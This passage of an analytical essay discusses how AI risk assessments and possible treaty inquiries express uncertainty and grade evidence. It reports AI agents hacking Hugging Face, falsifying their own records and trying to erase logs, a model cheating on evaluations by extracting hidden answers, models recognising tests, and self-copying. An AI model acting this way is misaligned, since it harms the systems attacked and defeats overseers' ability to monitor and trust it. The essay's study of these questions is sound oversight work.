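The "very likely" in the first row refers to phishing and comes from a table of cyber threats. In the same table, Bengio and colleagues call AI only "likely" to have contributed to influence operations, such as covert propaganda. They support the phishing judgment by saying that phishing is clearly within AI's abilities and citing several reports of AI use in real attacks, but for influence operations they cite only reports of use. Readers can tell that they are surer about phishing, but not by how much. "Very likely" starts at 90% on the IPCC's scale and at 80% on the US intelligence scale. They also quote another organisation's prediction that influence operations will "almost certainly" increase, without explaining whose definition of the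 term applies.

Other predictions depend on a condition. By 2030, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) could complete software projects lasting several days if the current trend continues. A slowdown wouldn't prove the prediction wrong, because the condition would no longer hold. An estimate of how likely the trend is to continue would make the prediction more useful.

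The result also depends heavily on the rate. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which agents completed software tasks that take a human expert 30 minutes about 80% of the time, with the length of these tasks doubling every seven months. Five months later the UN panel cited a doubling time of four to seven months. Starting from 30 minutes and allowing four years, the task length would reach about

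0.5 × 2^(48/7) ≈ 58 hours, or 0.5 × 2^(48/4) = 2,048 hours.

That is the difference between seven working days and roughly a working year. Neither end of the range comes with a probability.

Bengio and colleagues are more systematic when they describe the evidence. Their introduction separates risks with robust empirical evidence, such as harms from AI-generated media, from risks that researchers know mainly through modelling, laboratory studies and theory. This distinction resembles the evidence axis of the IPCC's grid but has no fixed grades.

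### The evidence dilemma, scenarios and forecasts

The International AI Safety Report explains uncertainty mainly through the "evidence dilemma", a term its January 2025 edition already used. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks takes time to collect. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave the public unprotected.

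This is a fair description of the problem, but a government can't tell from it when the evidence is good enough to act on. Under the earlier cost-benefit formula, a precaution that does four times as much good if the danger is real as harm if it isn't is worth taking when the probability of danger is above 20%. A minister would need to know whether that probability is closer to 2% or 40%, and "plausible" could describe either.

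To make the range of possible futures more specific, the 2026 edition added four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but remain unreliable | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
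| Progress slows | Useful assistants | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Five decades of steady growth in computing power |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible, and the report assigns them no probabilities. The scenarios help governments test whether a policy would work in very different conditions. But a reader might take the lack of probabilities to mean that each scenario has a 25% chance.

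Forecasts do give numbers, which readers can later compare with the results. The 2026 report draws on surveys of experts by the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would answer 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2027. Their median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.

Numbers can also describe disagreement more precisely than the phrase "experts disagree". In a pilot study that the report cites, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. A government that would prepare for such progress only if the probability were above 10% can see that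 its decision depends on which group it trusts. It learns much less from the report's account of loss of control, which describes expert disagreement over future capabilities, behaviour and deployment without giving figures.

The report's chapters on capabilities and risks also discuss gaps in the evidence. The discussion of loss of control matters most for AI red lines. Bengio and colleagues warn that even if people agreed on thresholds for dangerous capabilities, it would be difficult to tell when a system had crossed them, because capabilities may interact in ways that researchers don't yet understand. The report lists red lines among the methods for reducing risk and mentions problems with consensus and enforcement, but it makes no policy recommendations.

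### Who controls the text

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and has ultimate responsibility for it, and its writers have full discretion over the content. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate people to an Expert Advisory Panel, which reads a draft and gives technical feedback. Governments don't approve the report line by line, as they do with the IPCC's summaries.

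China, India and Saudi Arabia all have nominees on the advisory panel. All three are among the governments that challenged confidence levels or likelihood terms at IPCC meetings. Their nominees can ask for weaker wording in the AI report but can't delay publication until they get it. The drawback is that no government has to stand by the report. According to its disclaimer, it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, or even those of the chair or any individual writer.

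Calibrated language would be easier to protect under this arrangement than it is at the IPCC. Readers would know that a "high confidence" grade was the writers' own judgment and not a diplomatic compromise, though they would still have to trust the writers to apply the grades consistently.

AI companies also comment on the draft, and those that reviewed the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That is reasonable for a survey of a field, because the companies know things about their systems that outsiders don't. In a breach inquiry, one of them might be the accused, so the investigators would need stricter rules about who could see a draft and how each comment was handled.

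### The UN panel and its consensus rule

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July, just before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. They had full discretion over the report's text, and the *International AI Safety Report* gave its writers the same discretion.

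The panel describes the report as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. The panel's co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, told reporters that it had been deliberately cautious and had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National.

This kind of consensus rule works like a yes-or-no verdict on each finding. Readers learn that a statement passed, but not whether 25 or all 40 members supported it, or which statements narrowly failed. The rule also fits poorly with the panel's mandate to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus.

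Agreement among scientists is different from the probability of an event. All 40 members of the panel could agree that a disaster has a 10% chance of happening. If the panel published probabilities, that finding would meet the consensus rule. Without them, the members must either leave the disaster out or use a word like "may".

The UN panel warns in its executive summary that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In the 2007 US estimate on Iran, "may" could mean that the analysts were unable to assess the likelihood. The panel could mean the same, or it could mean that its members see a serious chance of catastrophe.

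The panel also writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. This has the same weakness as the IAEA's statement that it cannot provide assurance about Iran. The panel's statement would be true whether agents disobeyed once in a million tasks or in every second task. The panel adds that evidence of actual violations is accumulating, which is more informative.

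The two assessments can leave different impressions of how chatbots affect mental health. The UN panel writes that sycophantic AI, which tells users what they want to hear, "has been linked to" severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Bengio and colleagues mention media reports of psychosis and suicide among chatbot users, but add that systematic studies are lacking and that there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. Both statements can be true, because a link need not be a cause, and the panel may have had newer evidence. If both had graded the evidence for causation on a common scale, readers could have seen whether the two groups disagreed.

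The two assessments are not fully independent, so their agreement does not amount to two separate lines of evidence. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and two more UN panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN panel's description of the evidence dilemma also closely resembles the one in the earlier report.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report* adds that the next annual report will inform a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, and that the panel will also issue shorter briefs on fast-moving topics. Neither announcement explains how the panel will express uncertainty. If the panel wants a common scale for the 2027 report, its members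 will have to agree on one soon and practise using it.

### An IPCC-style scale for AI

The arguments for using a scale in climate assessments also apply to these assessments. The most practical one is that a scale would let governments compare editions. Someone who reads in 2026 that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly" can't tell whether experts have become more worried since 2025. A scale would also distinguish a risk that is probably small from one that nobody has studied properly.

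An IPCC-style scale would not give every risk a probability, however, because authors withhold one when evidence and agreement are both weak. The table applies this rule to four possible findings from the 2026 report. The descriptions in the last column are illustrative:

| Possible finding | Evidence described by Bengio and colleagues | Likely result under the IPCC's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in cyber operations | Strong evidence from several sources | High confidence, or a plain statement of fact |
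| AI is reducing demand for early-career workers in exposed jobs | Several studies found a decline, but the research is recent | "Medium evidence, medium agreement" |
| AI has made cyberattacks more frequent and severe overall | Difficult to separate from other causes | A description of the evidence, without a likelihood |
| AI systems could escape human control | Laboratory studies and theory, with strong disagreement among experts | "Limited evidence, low agreement", without a likelihood |

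The table would help a minister see quickly that the findings are based on very different evidence. But it gives no probability for loss of control, which may be the risk where a minister most wants one. For that risk, a survey showing the estimates of named groups of forecasters side by side would be more useful.

The speed of AI development is a stronger objection. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 and note that some studies of whether AI helps people make biological weapons quickly became outdated. A "high confidence" finding that AI systems can't do something might be wrong within months, and the official label would make people slower to doubt it. Printing the date of the evidence beside each grade and revising the grades between reports could reduce this risk. The UN panel's planned briefs would be a convenient place to do this.

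Some grades would also be hard for readers to check, because AI companies keep much of their data private and evaluators sometimes withhold results about biological and chemical weapons that could be dangerous to publish. Assessors could still explain which part of the evidence is secret and lower their confidence accordingly.

On balance, both assessments would be better with a short page of definitions. The *International AI Safety Report* already uses "likely", "very likely" and "strong evidence", so readers have to rely on grades it doesn't define. Defining those words would take little work, but a full scale would take more, since even some IPCC authors confuse likelihood with confidence.

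### From a general risk to an accused developer

Even a perfectly graded assessment would not tell investigators whether a particular company broke a rule. Bengio and colleagues quote a finding that identity-based cyberattacks, in which intruders pose as legitimate users, rose by 32% in the first half of 2025. Suppose AI caused the entire increase, and that there would otherwise have been no change. Using the earlier formula for increased risk, the probability that a given attack would not have happened without AI is

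1 − 1/1.32 ≈ 24%.

A researcher could be certain that AI had increased the number of attacks, while an investigator with no other information should conclude that AI probably didn't cause the particular attack they are investigating. Neither would know which company's model the attackers had used.

The invented case of the self-copying model has the same problem. The accused developer could defend itself by quoting the 2026 report, which found that current models couldn't reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Its accuser could quote the next part of the passage, which describes a laboratory study in which a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. But the evidence for both statements is from before December 2025 and doesn't show what the developer's model did in June.

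Investigators could still use a general assessment as a starting point. If most models could not copy themselves, investigators would need stronger evidence from the logs to conclude that the accused developer's model had copied itself. Once they had tested that model, the result should count for more than a survey of other models.

Assessing evidence and investigating a breach also require different powers. Assessment writers synthesise what others have found, and they can report that evidence is missing without having to obtain it. Investigators have to obtain logs, question staff and give the accused a chance to reply. When Bengio and colleagues describe a specific incident, they often just attribute the claim. For example, they write that an unnamed AI developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. They don't grade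 the claim or judge whether the developer had done enough to prevent the attack, but a breach inquiry would have to do both.

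## Whether evidence about AI systems can support graded terms

AI developers and outside investigators already publish findings on who carried out an attack, what a model can do and how a group of AI agents behaved. Some come with a confidence level or a hedge such as "cannot rule out". None of the findings discussed here came from a treaty inquiry, but a panel on AI red lines would have to grade the same kinds of evidence.

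### Naming the attacker

In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that hackers were using its coding tool against about thirty companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The full report, issued under the same title, makes the attribution without giving a confidence level. Neither version defines "high confidence" or explains what evidence pointed to China. Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep that evidence secret, but a government accused in this way would not know what to rebut.

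The full report's estimate that AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work is a share of the work, not the probability that the attribution is right. A day after the announcement, Anthropic corrected another figure, "thousands of requests per second". The AI had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The full report treats the attack's speed as proof that the AI was working largely alone. That conclusion still holds, because even the corrected speed is beyond a human hacker, but Anthropic had stated the wrong figure without any hedge.

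OpenAI had better evidence when it traced an attack to its own systems. In July 2026, agents it was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had no indication on 19 July that its agents were connected to the attack. A day later it had evidence that they "may have been involved", and it then judged a connection "likely". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published on 26 August, states without qualification that the company's models had compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

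The attribution rested on matching records from OpenAI and Hugging Face. The agents' stored files contained login credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found one of OpenAI's server names and the same outside storage account. OpenAI (2026) brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to check its account. The two companies had found the same traces, one working from the attacker's side and the other from the victim's, which is about as good as evidence of responsibility gets. But OpenAI was accusing itself, and a developer that wanted to hide a breach would not have compared its findings with those of its victim.

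Early accounts of the motive and scale held up less well. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to their test. A month later METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they seemed mainly to want to know how the test was scored. METR also found that about 700 agents had taken part, not one or two, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). A breach panel should therefore grade responsibility, scale and motive separately, because it may be certain about responsibility while still guessing about scale and motive.

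### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own rules on dangerous capabilities. Under it, a model can reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated, "We now believe Astra meets" it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, dropped the word "believe".

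The 2007 estimate on Iran used "cannot rule out" to mean "unlikely". A reader who gave the phrase that meaning in OpenAI's August warning would have been misled, because OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion within four weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) paraphrased the warning as "could meet", which doesn't indicate the probability either.

By September OpenAI had more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but the company worried that the answers had been in its training data, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, and it turned previously unknown flaws in both into working attacks. This mix of evidence is sensible, but the threshold refers to "many"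 systems, and OpenAI did not explain how it concluded "many" from these examples.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and extended its monitoring, on the basis of a "cannot rule out" judgment. This supports the view that precautions that impose little burden need only a low probability. But a precaution can come to be treated as a finding. In July, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it was "treating" Sol as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. A month later it wrote that it had "assessed" Sol at that level. If a panel treated an accused developer as being in breach while gathering evidence, the developer would have reason to fear that this treatment would become a finding in the same way.

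### Evidence that the accused system can change

Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the Hugging Face attack. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR graded many of its answers in ordinary English:

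| Question | METR's answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the message activity came from agents in the records? | "Well over 95%" | Traced a random sample of 100 messages |
| Had agents altered the stored messages? | "Unlikely", but "cannot rule it out" | Saw attempts, but none that succeeded |
| Had agents erased recent parts of their own records by resetting their environment? | "Relatively confident" that they had not by 13 July | A long history of failed attempts |
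| Did the AI model that helped with the analysis mislead the investigators? | "Cannot rule out" | Noticed no lies, but might not have detected them |

The first answer, "well over 95%", fits the evidence reasonably well. Even if the investigators traced all 100 messages, the true share could be as low as 97%, because a share of 97% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

"Cannot rule out" works less well, because METR used it both for something it thought unlikely and for something it had little ability to detect. A breach panel needs a different phrase for each. For the second case, it could say "we could not test this", which would also show the deciding body where to order more work.

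AI agents can also tamper with the evidence about themselves, a problem that climate scientists and nuclear inspectors don't have with the climate or uranium. In the case in the table's last row, the material was far too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Its analysis contained errors that the investigators missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Agents had also planted small falsifications in about 7% of the records.

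METR was less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. OpenAI had also set the scope and could redact non-public information. METR acknowledged that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some drafting decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. A treaty could allow for both, with a dated first finding and a final one that lists every grade that has changed.

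### Eleven hours or 270

Graded findings can also mislead when a probability hides a choice about what to count. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon". This is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated those attempts:

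| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tests can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the first would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The last is nearly seven working weeks.

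If a treaty banned the release of any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, Sol would probably comply under the first method, probably break the rule under the second and certainly break it under the third. Investigators who used only the first method could report a fairly low probability of a breach. That figure would account for the scatter in the test results but not for uncertainty about whether cheating counts as success, which matters much more here. Negotiators would have to settle that question in the treaty. METR's standard method makes sense for measuring skill, but a safety rule might count cheating as success, since a model that reaches a forbidden result by cheating has still reached it.

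METR reached a judgment despite the failed measurement. Other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, so METR did not believe that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Some of those scores came from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's text. METR did not change its conclusions as a result of the approval process, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

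### Models that recognise a test

METR also saw Sol reasoning about the test environment. It found Sol's fairly open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. This makes it hard to choose a confidence term when a test finds no misbehaviour.

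Suppose investigators start with a 50% probability that a model is dangerous. A safe model passes their test 99% of the time. A dangerous one passes 30% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, and 95% of the time if it does. After a pass, the probability that the model is dangerous is either

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.99) ≈ 23%, or 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99) ≈ 49%.

In the second case the test has told them almost nothing.

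Even when a model isn't hiding anything, how often it misbehaves depends on the test setup. OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack off-limits infrastructure instead of solving their assigned task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, but OpenAI warned that the figures did not describe normal use. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as finding that the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the setup and instructions of the public ChatGPT. If a hundredfold drop applied to the 56%, the rate would be about 0.6%, and the developer would cite that figure while an accuser cited the 56%.

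Investigators should rerun the model under the conditions of the alleged breach, but they may not be able to. METR could not query the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a reasonable safety measure, but a treaty would have to require developers to keep such a model in a form that inspectors can run securely.

### What 95% confidence demands

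Some researchers have tried to quantify confidence in an AI model's safety before its release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Its main claim is usually a yes-or-no statement, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) asked how sure a decision-maker could be that such a claim was true.

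They compare the problem to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun and such predictions have been right 19 times out of 20, one can have 95% confidence in the forecast. The 95% describes the forecaster's method and record, regardless of any probability stated in the forecast. Nobody has a comparable record for AI safety cases.

Barrett and colleagues then worked through a small part of a case that a model could not help with cyberattacks. It had seven components, all of which had to hold. They used two methods, one that multiplies the confidence in each component and one that adds up the doubts. To reach 95% overall, each component needed about 99.3%:

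0.993⁷ ≈ 95%, and 1 − (7 × 0.007) ≈ 95%.

With 90% confidence in each, overall confidence would fall to 48% under the first method and 30% under the second. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% confidence in judgments about future events, and a full safety case would have many more components. They add that a different structure, such as several independent arguments for the same claim, might do better.

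The same arithmetic applies to an accusation with several elements, but investigators usually need fewer of them and are assessing past events. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that outside challengers look for flaws in the argument. A breach panel could easily adopt this by assigning one member to argue for the accused's innocence.

They also propose using language models instead of human experts to estimate the probabilities. The models would follow the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and then revise them after seeing the group's answers. Others could repeat the exercise and read the reasoning, but they would also repeat any error the models share. METR's experience with Sol is a good reason not to let models grade an accusation on their own.

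### Ranges and the knowledge behind them

A more modest option is to publish a range of probabilities and rate the knowledge behind it. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, take this approach from risk science, the study of how to assess and communicate risk. Instead of saying that an AI model has a 40% chance of producing false information, an assessor could say 25–50%. The lower figure is the chance of two heads in two coin tosses, and the upper is the chance of heads in one. The assessor then rates the underlying knowledge as strong, moderate or weak.

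The rating describes what the assessors know, not how well they worked, so investigators who work carefully with poor data should rate their knowledge as weak. That would make it easier to admit that the logs were bad. AI researchers have little practice at reporting uncertainty, though. Wilson and colleagues reviewed fairness tests of AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the results came with no estimate of how much they might vary.

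Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful about numbers in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can list most of the ways a reactor or an aircraft might fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system, and it is hard to get well-calibrated estimates from experts. One framework they describe therefore sorts risks into broad bands and records the assumptions behind each. The problem of listing possibilities is less serious for a breach inquiry, which deals with one past event and can usually list the possible explanations, but the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates applies fully.

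### Checking calibration with a handful of cases

A panel on AI red lines might handle too few accusations in its first years to show whether its confidence grades are accurate. Suppose it grades five accusations at 80% and four turn out to be true, which is the share it predicted. If the panel were well calibrated, at least four would turn out to be true 74% of the time. But if it were overconfident, and its "80%" accusations were true only 60% of the time, this would still happen 34% of the time. Thirty cases would usually reveal the overconfidence, but they could take decades to accumulate.

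The panel could gather evidence faster by practising on staged intrusions. Engineers could run these on test servers, some with an AI agent and others with a person imitating one, and have the panel grade each case without knowing which it was. A hundred such exercises would reveal any large bias, though real cases would probably be messier.

It could also score every claim in a report separately. The Hugging Face inquiry covered the models involved, the number of agents, their motives and the completeness of the records. Five investigations with ten such claims each would give 50 scores. These would be less informative than scores from 50 separate cases, because one bad log can undermine several claims, but much more informative than only five scores.

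### An intrusion that is 62% likely to be a breach

Imagine a treaty that forbids any AI agent to break into a computer system unless a human directs it to. A research institute reports that somebody has copied files from its servers, and accuses a developer whose agents were running a test that week. Investigators estimate three probabilities:

- 98% that an intrusion occurred, because the server records show it clearly
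- 85% that the developer's agent did it, if there was an intrusion, because account names match in both sets of logs
- 75% that no human directed the agent, if the first two are true, because no surviving instruction mentions the institute but a quarter of the instruction logs are missing

The probability of a breach is

0.98 × 0.85 × 0.75 ≈ 62%.

This is the conjunction problem again, since each element looks more probable than the whole accusation. The remaining 38% is split among three innocent explanations:

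| Explanation | Probability |
|---|---|
| The agent broke in without human direction | 62% |
| The agent broke in because a human directed it | 21% |
| Somebody else broke in | 15% |
| There was no intrusion | 2% |

The second row is innocent only under this ban, since a person who ordered the intrusion would presumably have committed a crime.

A breach with a 62% probability is "likely" under ICD 203 but only "more likely than not" on the IPCC's scale. That probability meets the ordinary civil standard of proof but falls short of clear and convincing evidence (about 75%).

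The investigators could also give ranges, such as 97–99%, 80–90% and 65–85% for the three elements. Multiplying the lowest values gives 50%, and the highest 76%. The resulting range is a little too wide, because the three estimates are unlikely to be all too high or all too low.

A body that publishes graded findings could write:

> A breach is likely (about 62%, range 50–76%). Our knowledge is moderate because a quarter of the instruction logs are missing. The main alternative is that a human directed the agent (21%).

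A body that gives verdicts, and requires clear and convincing evidence, would write:

> The panel has not established a breach of the ban on autonomous intrusion.

Under the ordinary civil standard, the panel would have to announce a breach on the same evidence. Either way, readers would not learn that there was an 83% probability (0.98 × 0.85) that the developer's agent broke in, with or without a human's direction. If the treaty also made it an offence to let an agent break in, whoever directed it, the panel could find the developer in breach of that rule even under the stricter standard.

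If the work is split and the treaty uses the earlier thresholds of 60% for suspension and 90% for sanctions, the finding body would publish the graded text and the deciding body would add:

> The best estimate exceeds the threshold for suspension but not for sanctions, so we suspend access to the agent and impose no sanctions.

If the investigators had put the third element at 70% instead of 75%, the total would have been 58% and the developer would have kept its customers. The range also extends below 60%, so the treaty would have to state whether the deciding body uses the best estimate or the bottom of the range.
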